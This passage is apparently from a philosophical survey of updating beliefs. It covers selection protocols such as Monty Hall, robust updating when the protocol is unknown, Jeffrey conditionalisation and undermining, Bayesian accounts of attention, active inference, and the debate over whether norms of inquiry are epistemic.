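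Overlapping reports can satisfy the condition, as they do for the host who tosses a coin between the goats, but only if the coin is fair. If he opens the lower-numbered of the two goat doors 60% of the time, and you see him open door 2, door 1 has a probability of 0.6, not 0.5. Jaeger proves that a protocol satisfies the condition without such fine tuning only if it is equivalent to picking a measuring instrument at random, without regard to the truth, and reporting its reading. This class includes investigators who narrow down the possibilities step by step and choose each check in the light of earlier results. They are much the same selectors whose choices cancelled in the previous section. The separation view therefore covers the cases in which an agent can safely ignore the protocol, and most of the remaining cases depend on luck.

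### Conditionalising on having heard the report

A defender of separation can treat the speaker's choice of report as further evidence, like the colleague's order for a second test. Conditionalising on both that choice and the report's content gives 1/6. Van Ommen and colleagues attribute the error to conditioning in the wrong space, not to conditioning itself. The naive agent leaves out part of the evidence and so violates the requirement of total evidence.

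On this reply, the same updating rule applies whether the case involves a host, a jailer or a die. That seems right as a claim about how people should update. But to apply the rule, the updater needs probabilities for what the selector would have reported in situations that didn't arise, and the content of the evidence doesn't supply them.

### When the protocol is unknown

Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that updating correctly on incomplete observations requires knowing the protocol, but he also observed that "we do not always have protocols in practical problems." De Cooman and Zaffalon quote this remark in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* and illustrate it with a medical test that is never wrong. One patient in a hundred has the disease, and a particular patient's result is missing. Naive conditioning treats the missing result as uninformative and leaves the chance of disease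 at 1%. But if only positive results go missing, the patient is certainly ill, and if only negative results do, the patient is certainly healthy. If half of the positive results and 1% of the negative ones go missing, the chance of disease is about 34%. A doctor who doesn't know why results go missing can't choose between these figures.

A Bayesian can treat the protocol as one more unknown and assign it a prior. This works well for Monty Hall. If every value of $q$ is equally likely, its average is 1/2, and door 1 gets 1/3, as it did with the fair coin. Assigning a prior is much harder when nobody can list the possible reports. Grünwald and Halpern discuss the Judy Benjamin problem, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published in 1981. Judy is lost in a region with four equally likely quadrants, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters tells her by radio that if she is in Red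 territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular one of its quadrants, and then the radio dies. To build the sophisticated space, she would need a list of everything headquarters might have said and the circumstances in which they would have said it, which she is unlikely to have had before she called.

A common workaround is to adopt the probabilities that fit the message while staying closest to the old ones, as measured by relative entropy. This raises Judy's probability of being in Blue territory above 1/2, and it would do so whatever odds headquarters gave for the Red quadrants, except even ones. Like the prisoner, she could foresee the direction of the change, although the message contained nothing about Blue territory.

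The number of possible situations is another obstacle. If a computer tracks which of 100 people have a disease, there are already $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possibilities before it accounts for who might report what about them.

When there are finitely many possible reports, an agent can't tell from the reports alone whether it can ignore the protocol. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved in 1997 that coarsening at random is then consistent with any frequencies of reports. Someone who heard many reports about the die, and didn't know that it was fair, could maintain that coarsening at random holds by supposing that the die never lands on 3 or 4. Only knowledge of the die, not more reports, would refute this. Grünwald and Halpern describe the same difficulty in drug trials where some patients drop out. The analysis is much simpler if the drug affects the dropouts and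 the remaining patients alike, but the recorded data can't show whether it does. In one study, the physicians judged that the effects were very different.

### Updating without knowing the protocol

De Cooman and Zaffalon respond by allowing every possible protocol and keeping the whole range of posteriors that results. For the missing test, the range runs from 0 to 1, so it gives no guidance. They accept this as a consequence of the doctor's ignorance, which only more information about the test can reduce. The range can still be useful in other cases, such as Monty Hall, where $q/(1+q)$ runs from 0 to 1/2, so switching is never worse than staying, whatever the host's habits.

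*Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) gives the rule for a patient whose medical profile has gaps. The doctor considers every complete profile consistent with the known part and takes the lowest and highest probabilities of each disease. The rule assumes that a gap bears on the disease only through the missing value. It may leave several diagnoses, with no preference among them. De Cooman and Zaffalon show that further information about the protocol can shorten this list but can never restore a diagnosis the rule has excluded. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) extends the approach to records in which an unknown process produced some of the gaps and a process that coarsens at random produced the rest. Only the gaps of unknown origin require the doctor to consider every possible value.

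Van Ommen and colleagues want a single probability instead of a range. They treat updating as a game against an opponent who knows the truth and is not allowed to lie, but who chooses the protocol that makes your predictions as bad as possible. You choose the prediction with the smallest expected penalty under the worst protocol. A common penalty is the *logarithmic* one, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability you gave to what happened.

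If you hear that the die landed in {1, 2, 3, 4}, the best prediction under this penalty is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. The second report calls for 1/6 each for 3 and 4, and 1/3 each for 5 and 6. A 3 gets 1/6 after either report, so your opponent gains nothing by favouring one of them. Van Ommen and colleagues call this property *reverse coarsening at random*: the probability of an outcome is the same after every report compatible with it. The expected penalty is

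$$\tfrac23 \log_2 3 + \tfrac13 \log_2 6 \approx 1.92$$

under every protocol. Naive conditioning always gives the true number a probability of 1/4, for a penalty of 2. It therefore does worse than the robust rule whether the speaker is hostile, helpful or tossing a coin.

The guarantee limits the expected penalty, but it doesn't make the probabilities correct for the actual protocol. In the Monty Hall problem, the robust probability for door 1 is 1/3. But if the host opens door 3 whenever he can, the correct probability after he opens it is 1/2. Van Ommen and colleagues concede that real sources rarely try to be as uninformative as possible, since a newspaper, for example, may be trying to increase sales. They leave open how much the cautious rule loses when nobody is working against the agent.

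The robust answer can also depend on the penalty, whereas conditionalisation gives the same posterior whatever the penalty. Suppose door 3 in the Monty Hall problem becomes two doors, each with a 1/6 chance of hiding the car, while your door and the remaining one keep their chances of 1/3. The host must open either the two 1/6 doors together or the remaining 1/3 door. If he opens the two 1/6 doors, the robust probability for your door is 1/3 under the logarithmic penalty and about 0.38 under a penalty based on squared error. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that all penalties that treat the outcomes symmetrically give the same answer when every report leaves exactly two possibilities or when every report rules out exactly one. The ordinary Monty Hall problem meets both conditions. For most other sets of overlapping reports, they show that the logarithmic and squared-error penalties give different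 answers for some prior.

The robust rules let an agent update without knowing how often the selector makes each report, but they still require a list of the reports the selector could have made. If the alternative to {1, 2, 3, 4} had been {5, 6}, the reports wouldn't overlap, and 1/4 would be the correct chance of a 3. An agent therefore needs some model of the selector unless the selection is ignorable, and it can't establish that the selection is ignorable from the reports alone.

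## The view that existing beliefs decide what counts as evidence

The prisoner and the Monty Hall contestant knew exactly what they had been told, even if they didn't know why. Perception is often less clear. Someone who glances at a tablecloth in a dim room isn't given a sentence to conditionalise on. *Superconditioning* (2024) states that conditionalisation requires some of the propositions to which the agent already gives probabilities to fully capture the learning experience. The rule doesn't determine which propositions those are.

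Many philosophers think that what counts as evidence depends on what else the agent believes. If so, choosing the input to an update requires consulting the beliefs that the update is supposed to change, which casts doubt on the view that agents first settle their evidence and then update on it. A related idea in the mathematics of learning is that an observation should count for more when the learner is less sure.

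### What a glance teaches

Richard Jeffrey's rule, which handled the doctor's faded test strip, was meant for cases like the tablecloth. Take a *partition*, a list of possibilities $E_1, \dots, E_n$ of which exactly one is true. Suppose the glance moves their probabilities to $w_1, \dots, w_n$ without making any of them certain. Under *Jeffrey conditionalisation*, the new probability of any proposition A is

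$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E_i)\, w_i.$$

If one of the weights is 1, this is ordinary conditionalisation. The rule applies only when the experience leaves every probability conditional on an $E_i$ unchanged, a condition called *rigidity*. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* points out that, given rigidity, the formula follows from the probability axioms alone. The formula gives no guidance about learning from a glance until something supplies the partition and the weights, and the *input problem* is to find what supplies them.

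The probabilities a person should assign after an experience can't depend on the experience alone. If a dim but greenish look at a cloth always made "green" 40% probable, someone who had watched the cloth being dyed, and was 95% sure it was green, would have to drop to 40% after such a look.

Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that the experience instead fixes the factor by which the odds change. If the glance takes "green" from 0.2 to 0.4, the odds go from 1/4 to 2/3, a factor of 8/3. Daniel Garber replied in 1980 with a case in which the person looks again and has the same experience. The second glance should hardly matter, since it repeats what the first one showed. But Field's rule multiplies the odds by 8/3 again, which raises the probability to 0.64. Two more glances raise it to 0.93, so a person could become nearly certain of a colour by looking at it repeatedly in bad light.

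David Christensen raised a more general worry in 1992 about *confirmational holism*, the claim that the rational response to an experience can depend on the agent's prior beliefs as well as on the experience. You learn about a cloth's color from a glance if you already know the lighting, but you learn about the lighting from the same glance if you already know the cloth is green, so no factor attached to the glance alone could cover both cases.

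Garber's case suggests that even the agent's beliefs may not be enough to determine how much a new experience should count. A probability of 0.4 for "green" could have come from an identical glance a moment ago or from a friend's vague remark, and the next glance should count for much less if there was an earlier one. The agent may remember the earlier glance, but perhaps only that the cloth "looked somewhat more green than blue", which is too rough to show that the new experience repeats it. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* concludes that old probabilities and a new experience probably don't determine the new probabilities, while granting that the argument isn't conclusive. The argument relies on Jeffrey's assumption that agents have no propositions that describe their experiences exactly, so an agent that kept an exact log of its inputs would not have this problem.

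### A trick light

Jonathan Weisberg found a sharper difficulty in 2009. Suppose the cloth is either red or green, with a probability of 0.5 each. There is a 0.1 chance that the room has a trick light, which can make a cloth look either colour whatever its real one. A coin toss settled the colour and a die roll settled the lighting, so the two are independent. The cloth looks red, and the probability of red (R) goes up to 0.95. Now apply Jeffrey's rule to the partition of red and green. By rigidity, the probability of the trick light (T) given each colour stays where it was:

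$$P_{\text{new}}(T \mid R) = P_{\text{old}}(T \mid R) = 0.1, \qquad P_{\text{new}}(T \mid \neg R) = P_{\text{old}}(T \mid \neg R) = 0.1.$$

The trick light is therefore still independent of the colour. Then the person looks up and sees that the light is a trick one. Her new probability for red is

$$P_{\text{new}}(R \mid T) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(T \mid R)\,P_{\text{new}}(R)}{P_{\text{new}}(T)} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1} = 0.95.$$

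Her confidence that the cloth is red should fall back to 0.5. Her only reason for going above 0.5 was how the cloth looked, and that is no longer evidence of its colour. This is called *undermining*, because the fact about the light removes her reason for thinking the cloth is red without being evidence that it is green. Jeffrey's rule, applied in this way, can't account for this. Ordinary conditionalisation on "the cloth is red" does worse, since it would leave her certain that the cloth is red whatever she learned about the light.

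Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, blames the form of the input. On this account the glance doesn't deliver "the cloth is red". It delivers evidence with conditions attached: if the light is normal, the evidence is that the cloth is red, and if it is a trick light, there is no evidence about the colour at all. The agent should divide her probabilities according to the background theories $t_i$, and within each theory conditionalise on the evidence $e_i$ that she would have if it were true:

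$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A \mid t_i \wedge e_i)\,P_{\text{old}}(t_i).$$

For the cloth, this gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The total is the same as before, but its components are different.

| Light and cloth | Before the glance | Jeffrey's rule on colour | Holistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal, red | 0.45 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| normal, green | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0 |
| trick, red | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
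| trick, green | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

When the agent learns that the light is a trick light, she keeps only the last two rows. These favour red by 19 to 1 under Jeffrey's rule but are equal under the holistic rule, so her credence in red returns to 0.5 under the holistic rule.

It matters that the conditions apply to the evidence. Someone who simply conditionalised on "if the light is normal, the cloth is red" would delete the second row and scale up the rest, raising the chance of a trick light from 0.10 to 0.18. If the cloth looked green, the chance would rise by the same amount. She could foresee this rise before opening her eyes, so a bookmaker could exploit it. He could sell her a bet for $99 that pays $110 if the light is normal, then buy it back for $90 after she has looked, whichever colour she sees.

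A separatist may not lose much at first by accepting Gallow's rule. The list of conditional evidence depends on the agent's experience, not on her beliefs about it, so a selector could still pass the list to an updater. Whether "the cloth is red" is her evidence depends on the actual state of the light. Her beliefs about the light matter because she doesn't know which entry on the list applies.

The simple rule also never changes the probability of a background theory. Suppose the trick light is replaced with a red bulb, which makes every cloth look red. A red look is then twice as likely under the bulb as under normal light, so it should raise the probability of the bulb from 0.10 to 0.18, but the holistic rule leaves it at 0.10. Gallow repairs this by letting theories gain or lose probability according to how well they predicted the evidence they agree on, in this case that the cloth looks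 red. The order in which experiences arrive can also change the result. To prevent that, the agent has to go back to her original prior and apply all her conditional evidence at once. Ordinary conditionalisation lets her discard evidence once she has used it, but the repaired rule requires her to keep all of it, because her current probabilities no longer contain all the information she needs for the next update.

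### Conditionalising on how things look

If the theories agree that the cloth looks red, one could conditionalise on that. Allowing for the trick light, the probability that the cloth looks red is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The probability that it both looks red and is red is 0.475, so the probability that it is red becomes 0.475/0.5 = 0.95. The probability of a trick light stays at 0.1, and learning that there is one returns the probability of red to 0.5. Ordinary conditionalisation gets all these numbers right, and it would also handle the red bulb.

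Gallow grants this but thinks it only moves the problem. The agent might later learn that a neuroscientist slipped her a drug that makes her a poor judge of how colours look to her. That should undermine "the cloth looks red", but by Weisberg's argument it can't, since she conditionalised on it. She could retreat to "the cloth appears to look red", but the holist will find an underminer for that too. Gallow writes that "at no point would the conditionalizer start winning". The regress assumes that every such proposition can be undermined, which Gallow doesn't try to prove. Someone who thinks that beliefs about how things look right now are beyond doubt can stop at "the cloth looks red".

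This is the separatist's best option where it is available. The selector passes on a record that doesn't depend on beliefs about lamps, and those beliefs enter the updater as likelihoods. A printed test result or a stored sensor reading fits this pattern well, because one can doubt the sensor's accuracy without doubting which number it recorded. Human vision fits it less well. The agent also needs a prior probability for each look under each combination of cloth and light. In the example, the probability of a red look under the trick light was 0.5, but having no reason to expect red over green isn't quite the same as giving each a probability of 0.5.

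Jeffrey's defenders keep his rule and change the partition. In *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, Wagner (2011) objects that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition for which rigidity plainly fails. The glance changes how probable the trick light is given each colour, so colour alone is the wrong partition. In *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, Huber (2014) also denies that undermining is a problem for conditionalisers. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, again relies on choosing the proper partition. If the partition is the four rows of the table and the weights are the last column, Jeffrey's rule gives exactly the same result as the holistic rule.

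So the formal problem has a solution, but the last column comes from outside the rule, as Miller (2016) says explicitly in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*. Miller separates the changes that experience causes directly from those that the rule then derives, and counts the new link between colour and lighting as a direct change. The direct changes can vary a good deal. Suppose a look at a ball makes "red" 0.7 probable and "spherical" 0.9. The probability that it is both can still be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, so the probability of red given spherical can be anything from 2/3 to 7/9, and a value has to be fixed before Jeffrey's rule can be applied.

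Weisberg had anticipated this reply. He objected that combining how a thing looks with background beliefs about optics is "precisely the kind of work our update rule was supposed to do". Miller answers that no version of conditionalisation ever did that work. An experience isn't a proposition, so nobody can conditionalise on it, and every version of the rule starts from probabilities that something else has already changed. That seems a fair defence of Jeffrey, but it is awkward for the separatist. The update rule stays a clean formula because the agent has already weighed how the cloth looks against beliefs about lamps and drugs, which is itself a kind of updating.

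### How much an observation counts

Suppose there is no doubt about what the agent observed, because it is a number on a display. Her beliefs still affect how far it moves her. Say she is estimating the temperature of a room, and her prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of how unsure she is. The thermometer reads $y$, which is the true temperature plus Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$. Bayes' theorem then gives a Gaussian posterior with mean

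$$m_{\text{new}} = m + K(y - m), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}.$$

$K$ is the weight on the new observation. Suppose two people both expect a room to be 20 degrees, and a thermometer with a noise variance of 4 reads 26. The first person has just walked in and has a prior variance of 12, so her weight is 12/16 = 0.75 and she moves to 24.5 degrees. The second has been in the room all day and has a prior variance of 1, so his weight is 1/5 = 0.2 and he moves to 21.2 degrees.

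In one sense, the reading is equally strong evidence for both of them. A reading of 26 is about 90 times as likely if the room is at 26 degrees as if it is at 20, and both of them use that factor. They differ only in how probable they thought the temperatures were beforehand. So a separatist can treat the weight each gives the reading as the result of applying Bayes' theorem to the same piece of evidence.

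This is only partly reassuring, because giving an observation a small enough weight looks just like ignoring it. Someone who takes in only one reading in five, but trusts it completely, changes their estimate by the same amount on average as someone who gives every reading a weight of 0.2. Psychologists would call the first person inattentive, but they also use the word "attention" for the weights people give to competing cues.

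### Which cues an animal learns about

In classical conditioning, an animal learns which signals predict something that matters to it, such as food. Suppose a rat has learned that a blue light means half a pellet. One day a new red light comes on with the blue one, and two pellets arrive. The rat was wrong by a pellet and a half. Which light should it learn about?

Theories of conditioning often assumed that an animal can process only so much, so that attention has to ration access to learning. The answer also follows from statistics, with no limit on capacity. Suppose the amount of food is the sum of what the lights present each contribute, plus noise of variance $E$, and that the contributions drift slowly over time. The standard method for tracking quantities like these is the Kalman filter. In a simplified version, each light's estimate changes by the prediction error multiplied by

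$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2 + E},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the uncertainty about light $i$ and the sum covers the lights that are on. This is the thermometer formula with the uncertainty split among several cues. If the variance is 0.1 for the familiar blue light, 0.8 for the new red one and 0.1 for the noise, the weights are 0.1 and 0.8. The estimate for blue goes from 0.5 to 0.65 pellets, and the estimate for red goes from 0 to 1.2. Most of the learning goes to the red light, as if the rat were attending to it, because the rat knows least about it.

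A second kind of selection concerns which cue's prediction to use. Suppose the red light has predicted food reliably and now predicts one pellet. A green light was unrelated to food for most of the experiment but has lately predicted two. If both lights come on together for the first time, and each prediction is an estimate of the same total, the best forecast is an average weighted by reliability. If red is four times as reliable as green, the forecast is (4 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = 1.2 pellets. A cue can be reliable even though its current value is uncertain, for example when it clearly matters but the animal has seen it only a few times.

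The distinction helps with an old disagreement about which cues animals attend to. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend more to the cues that best predict an outcome. In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed nearly the reverse, that a cue gains attention when its consequences have been surprising and loses it once the animal knows what follows. The first formula is close to Pearce and Hall's theory because it makes animals learn faster about uncertain cues. Weighting by reliability is closer to Mackintosh's, although his theory was also about the speed of learning. Both theories could therefore be partly right, one about how fast animals learn about a cue and the other about how much they rely on it. In the simple Kalman filter, however, uncertainty depends on how often the animal has seen each cue, not on how wrong its predictions were. Reproducing Pearce and Hall's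 effect of past surprises requires a more elaborate version, in which the animal also learns how changeable the world is.

The weights in this derivation come from the animal's uncertainty, but nothing selects evidence before the animal updates on it. The rat sees both lights and all the food, and the "attention" is a property of a correct update. The derivation therefore supports the view that beliefs govern attention less than it first appears to. It would count against separation if the same uncertainty also determined where the animal looks. Rats show some sign of this, turning towards a light again when its predictive accuracy changes.

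In *Human reinforcement learning processes act on learned attentionally-filtered representations of the world*, Leong and Niv tested both directions in people. On each trial, participants chose one of three options, each made up of a face, a house and a tool. In each game, only one category mattered, and one feature in it, such as a saw, raised the chance of a reward from 25% to 75%. Eighteen participants saw everything. Another 19 had to press a button for each category they wanted to see before choosing, which let the experimenters record their attention.

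In the button version, people looked at an average of 2.34 categories at the start of a game and 1.67 by the end. A model in which they looked at categories where they had already found valuable features predicted their button presses better than one in which they simply looked at fewer categories as the game went on, so what they had learned evidently influenced what they looked at next. This resembles Mackintosh's theory more than Pearce and Hall's, because value attracted attention and uncertainty had no special role in the model.

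The evidence for the other direction, that attention limits learning, is less direct. A crude model that updated only the features of the option people had just chosen, and let the rest fade, described their choices better than a full Bayesian model that tracked every feature. Two of the three models also fitted the button version better, where Leong and Niv could restrict learning to what people had viewed. But people can't learn about a face they never uncovered, so that restriction is partly built into the task. More interestingly, the two groups learned equally fast. This suggests that the people who could see everything were also using only part of it, although equal learning could have other causes.

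If that is right, the two processes form a loop. A few lucky rewards raise the value of a tool, the person looks at tools more, and the next update is mostly about tools. Researchers can still describe each half separately, as Leong and Niv did by fitting a model of learning to people's choices and another model to where they looked. But the model of looking took its inputs from the model of learning, so predicting where people looked required first estimating what they had learned.

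### One model for believing and looking

Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, makes what counts as evidence depend on the agent's existing beliefs. The agent has a *generative model*, a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world produce observations and how the agent's actions change those states. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses one such model both to revise beliefs and to decide what to observe.

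For the beliefs, the agent looks for the distribution $Q$ over hidden states $s$ that minimises the *variational free energy* of an observation $o$:

$$F = D_{\text{KL}}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln P(o \mid s)\big].$$

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new beliefs have moved from the prior. The second favours beliefs that make the observation likely. If $Q$ can take any form, the minimum is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, so thus far the theory is conditionalisation in different notation. If the agent considers only simpler forms of $Q$, the result approximates that posterior.

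For actions, the agent scores each plan $u$ by its *expected free energy*:

$$G(u) = -\,(\text{expected information gain}) - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o \mid c)\big].$$

Here $P(o \mid c)$ is high for the outcomes the agent prefers, and plans with a low $G$ are more probable. Information gain is the distance between the beliefs the agent would have with the new observation and without it. The expected gain from a test changes with every update. When the doctor's probability for her patient is 0.30, the original test has an expected gain of about 0.24 bits and the sharper one about 0.46. If her probability were already 0.94, the original test would have an expected gain of only about 0.07 bits.

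Friston and colleagues argue that because the value of an observation depends on current beliefs, there is no fixed mapping from observations to good plans for an agent to learn, and so "one cannot learn to be curious". This seems right for an agent that responds only to its current observation, but doubtful for one with a memory. An agent's beliefs depend on its prior and its history of observations, so a system that takes the whole history as input could in principle learn which question to ask after each history.

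Active inference uses one model for both selecting evidence and updating on it, and in a sense it treats the two as the same thing. The agent's plan is one more unknown in the model, and the agent chooses a plan by forming a belief about what it will do. But Friston and colleagues split the agent's beliefs into separate factors for hidden states, plans and the model's parameters, which they describe as partitioning belief updating into inference, planning and learning. The split is an approximation that makes the calculation manageable, so it is weak evidence that the three are separate in nature.

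The two formulas give a better reason to keep the distinction. $F$ uses an observation the agent already has, while $G$ averages over observations it might get. $G$ also includes the agent's preferences about outcomes. Two doctors with the same model and the same probability for the illness can therefore order different tests because one is more reluctant to put patients through an unpleasant procedure, and still agree about what any given result would show. The paper's simulations follow a similar order. An agent has to discover the rule that makes a choice correct, and can see the colour of each of several balls only by looking at it. It chooses where to look based on what should best distinguish the candidate rules, then compares the rules using what it has seen.

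Because choosing a test and updating on its result rely on the same model, an error in that model can distort both. Suppose the doctor believes that the original test detects 95% of cases and gives false alarms in only 5% of healthy people, when the real figures are 80% and 20%. She will expect 0.62 bits of information from it instead of 0.24, and so may choose it over the sharper test. If the result is positive, she will also raise her probability of disease to 0.89 instead of 0.63.

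## The view that inquiry and belief answer to the same norms

Suppose the doctor has the right error rates for both tests and conditionalises perfectly. She wants to know whether her patient is ill, and both tests are free, but she runs neither and spends the afternoon watching cars. Nothing she sees bears on the patient, so her probability that the patient is ill stays at 0.30, which is exactly what her evidence supports. Is she epistemically at fault, or only bad at her job?

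If choosing evidence is a purely practical matter, an investigator who chooses it badly is just bad at her job. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, holds that such failures are epistemic. Friedman also thinks that accepting this probably means giving up some of the most widely accepted norms for belief.

### Counting the windows of the Chrysler Building

Friedman calls the norms of inquiry "zetetic", from a Greek verb for seeking. Her argument starts from one of them, the *zetetic instrumental principle*, which says that if you want to figure out the answer to a question, you ought to take the necessary means to do so. Suppose you are in the window business and need to know today how many windows the Chrysler Building has. You stand outside Grand Central Station and count for an hour. While counting, you could instead learn a great deal about the people going past. You could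 also work things out from what you already know, such as the time in Shanghai or whether you have ever jogged more than ten thousand miles in total. If you did much of this, you would lose count, so under the principle you ought not to do it.

Epistemologists generally accept that you may believe a claim if you have excellent evidence for it, and that you may come to know anything you are in a position to know. These permissions still apply when you are busy with another inquiry, such as counting windows. You might have excellent evidence about a passer-by's hat but be unable to form a belief about it without losing count. The norm for belief then permits you to form that belief, while the norm for inquiry forbids it because you need to keep counting. If both norms are epistemic, epistemic norms contradict each other, and they will do so in almost any inquiry that takes concentration.

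Many epistemologists go further and hold that people *ought* to believe what their evidence supports. Someone counting windows is then required both to keep counting and to believe what her evidence supports, and she can't do both. Friedman compares the Bayesian norm that anyone who learns a proposition must conditionalise on it. The comparison works only up to a point, because a counter who never notices the hat hasn't learned anything about it. The conflict is clearest for evidence that she has but hasn't worked through. Friedman grants that a creature with far more processing power might count the windows and take in everything else. Flamini, in *On instrumental zetetic normativity*, likewise notes that inquirers with unlimited capacity and time would never face the conflict. The argument is therefore about agents who have to neglect some evidence to use the rest.

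Friedman resists resolving the conflict by calling the instrumental principle practical and leaving the norms for belief alone. She argues that people who follow the principle are doing what it takes to get from ignorance to knowledge. Many philosophers explain the norm of following one's evidence in the same way, as a means to knowledge, without concluding that it isn't epistemic. She also finds it arbitrary for epistemology to cover what people do with the information they happen to get but not how they get the information they need.

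Friedman therefore leans towards dropping the blanket permissions. She proposes that epistemic norms simply are norms of inquiry, and that people may believe what their evidence supports when doing so serves their inquiries in the right way. She acknowledges that this has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose you should be working out your share of a restaurant bill, but you eavesdrop and learn that someone at the next table had 28 people over for Thanksgiving. You now know this, so your belief is presumably justified, and it was presumably permissible to form a justified belief. Friedman's proposal implies that forming this belief was not permissible, so at least one of those presumptions must be given up.

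### Whether to take a stance, and which one

Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, accepts that the instrumental principle is epistemic and revises the norms for belief much less. The usual requirement conflates what to believe with what to take a stance on. Haziza's version applies only to someone who takes a stance. If you have excellent evidence for a claim and form an attitude to it, you ought to believe it. A counter who forms no opinion about hats satisfies both this norm and the instrumental principle.

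One reason for the change has nothing to do with inquiry. Someone with excellent evidence for two claims may be unable to form both beliefs at once. If nobody can have two duties that they can't jointly carry out, as Friedman assumes, the unconditional requirement already contradicts itself. It could also oblige people to spend all their waking hours forming trivial beliefs.

Haziza holds that if the counter forms a belief about the hat anyway, she is wrong to form it but not wrong to have it. Similarly, a student who takes a photograph of himself during an exam may break a rule against using phones, but he doesn't break it by still having the photograph afterwards. If the counter thinks about the hat again that evening, with the same evidence and nothing urgent to do, she should believe just what she believed before.

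This reply seems largely successful, and it suits conditionalisation well, since that rule also applies only once the agent has learned something. A permission with the same condition doesn't obviously conflict with the instrumental principle either. For example, a rule that drivers may use the left lane doesn't require anyone to drive. But Haziza removes the contradiction by separating the question of whether to take a stance, which may depend on many kinds of non-epistemic considerations, from the question of which stance to take, which depends on the evidence.

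Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, separates norms of inquiry from norms of belief by what they assess. Sherlock Holmes is interviewing a witness to a murder when he notices a bird flying strangely outside. If he watches the bird, he inquires irrationally, but his resulting beliefs about it may be rational. These judgements don't contradict each other because one is about his inquiry and the other is about his beliefs. Similarly, a lifeguard who sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide may be right to pick the nearest one without further thought, even if what she can see favours saving someone else first. In that case, her way of deciding is good, but she ought to have formed a different intention.

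Thorstad also objects that Friedman misdescribes the norms she wants to revise. Leading evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified when it fits the evidence, said explicitly that their theory wasn't about how to conduct inquiry. On Thorstad's account, the doctor at the window has a rational belief but inquired badly.

### A useful delusion and an idle truth

Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, tests Friedman's proposal on two beliefs. Enzo is a scientist whose colleagues dislike him, and he has overwhelming evidence of it. Facing this would wreck his research, so through wishful thinking he comes to believe that everyone in the lab thinks he is the friendliest person there. This makes him more confident, and he answers many more of the questions he cares about. Giada looks up from reading under a tree, sees a bird fly past, and believes that one did, although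 this answers no question of hers and may never help with one. If epistemic norms are whatever norms serve inquiry, Enzo's belief looks rational and Giada's has nothing to recommend it, which gets both cases wrong.

A defender of the proposal could say that everyone has a standing goal of believing truths, and that Giada's belief serves this goal while Enzo's works against it. Falbo replies that inquirers are allowed to put some questions ahead of others, and that Enzo's one false belief brings him many true ones. Friedman can't easily object to this ranking, because the person counting windows in her example also passes up many truths to learn the one she needs. The defender could instead say that wishful thinking is generally a poor way of getting knowledge, even if it helps Enzo. Falbo points out that this reply is close to the older theory that justified beliefs come from reliable abilities,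 and that it no longer has much to do with anyone's inquiries.

These cases are probably the best evidence against treating the two sets of norms as one. Falbo thinks they also threaten Thorstad's position. If a belief helps an inquiry, a norm of inquiry might apply to the belief itself, which could then be rational under one epistemic norm and irrational under another. Thorstad has a reply in a similar case, where a laboratory boss works better if she doesn't realise that her staff dislike her. It may be rational, as a strategy of inquiry, for her to bring herself to believe that they love her, but the resulting belief is still irrational.

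### Whether duties to inquire are practical

Falbo concludes that the norms of inquiry are practical. Someone who wants to cook a gourmet dinner has a reason to go to the grocery store, but nobody infers that special gastronomic norms govern shopping. An epistemic goal shouldn't make the norms for pursuing it epistemic either. Otherwise, as Sophie Horowitz has pointed out, there would be an epistemic norm for hungry inquirers to eat a sandwich, since people think better when they have eaten.

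Christoph Kelp rejects the comparison between inquiry and shopping because people can shop for groceries without wanting to cook, but a detective who examines a blood-spattered wall without trying to find anything out isn't inquiring. Falbo replies that chess and baseball also have built-in aims, and that we shouldn't want a separate kind of normativity for each.

The sandwich example shows that an act can help an inquiry without being epistemically good, but the choice of evidence may still be partly epistemic. A sandwich helps the doctor with whatever she is working on. The sharper test helps her with this question in particular, because its results are much more probable if one answer is true than if the other is. She uses this same fact about the evidence when she updates.

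It may also be hard to say which acts count as inquiry. In *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, Carr observes that gathering evidence is supposed to be the standard example, but that everything we do gathers evidence. Eating tacos, for example, gives you evidence that the salsa hasn't gone off. Carr still thinks the subject is worth keeping. If no special class of acts marks off the norms of inquiry, Carr argues, then either they are a distinctive *kind* of norm, which can assess any act, or the literature about them has no subject matter. Carr illustrates the distinctive kind with cases such as painful experiments on octopuses, which may be good as inquiry but still wrong.

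Flamini takes a middle position, on which reasons to inquire can be epistemic but duties to inquire can't. Knowledge is better than ignorance, which gives you some reason to look up a carbonara recipe you don't know but doesn't oblige you to. A chef at an Italian restaurant is obliged to look it up, but the job alone explains that obligation. A surgeon who is already certain which kidney to remove has no epistemic reason to check again, but professional ethics still requires it. So when the window counter's duty to concentrate conflicts with her permission to form beliefs, the conflict is between a practical duty and an epistemic permission, not between two epistemic norms.

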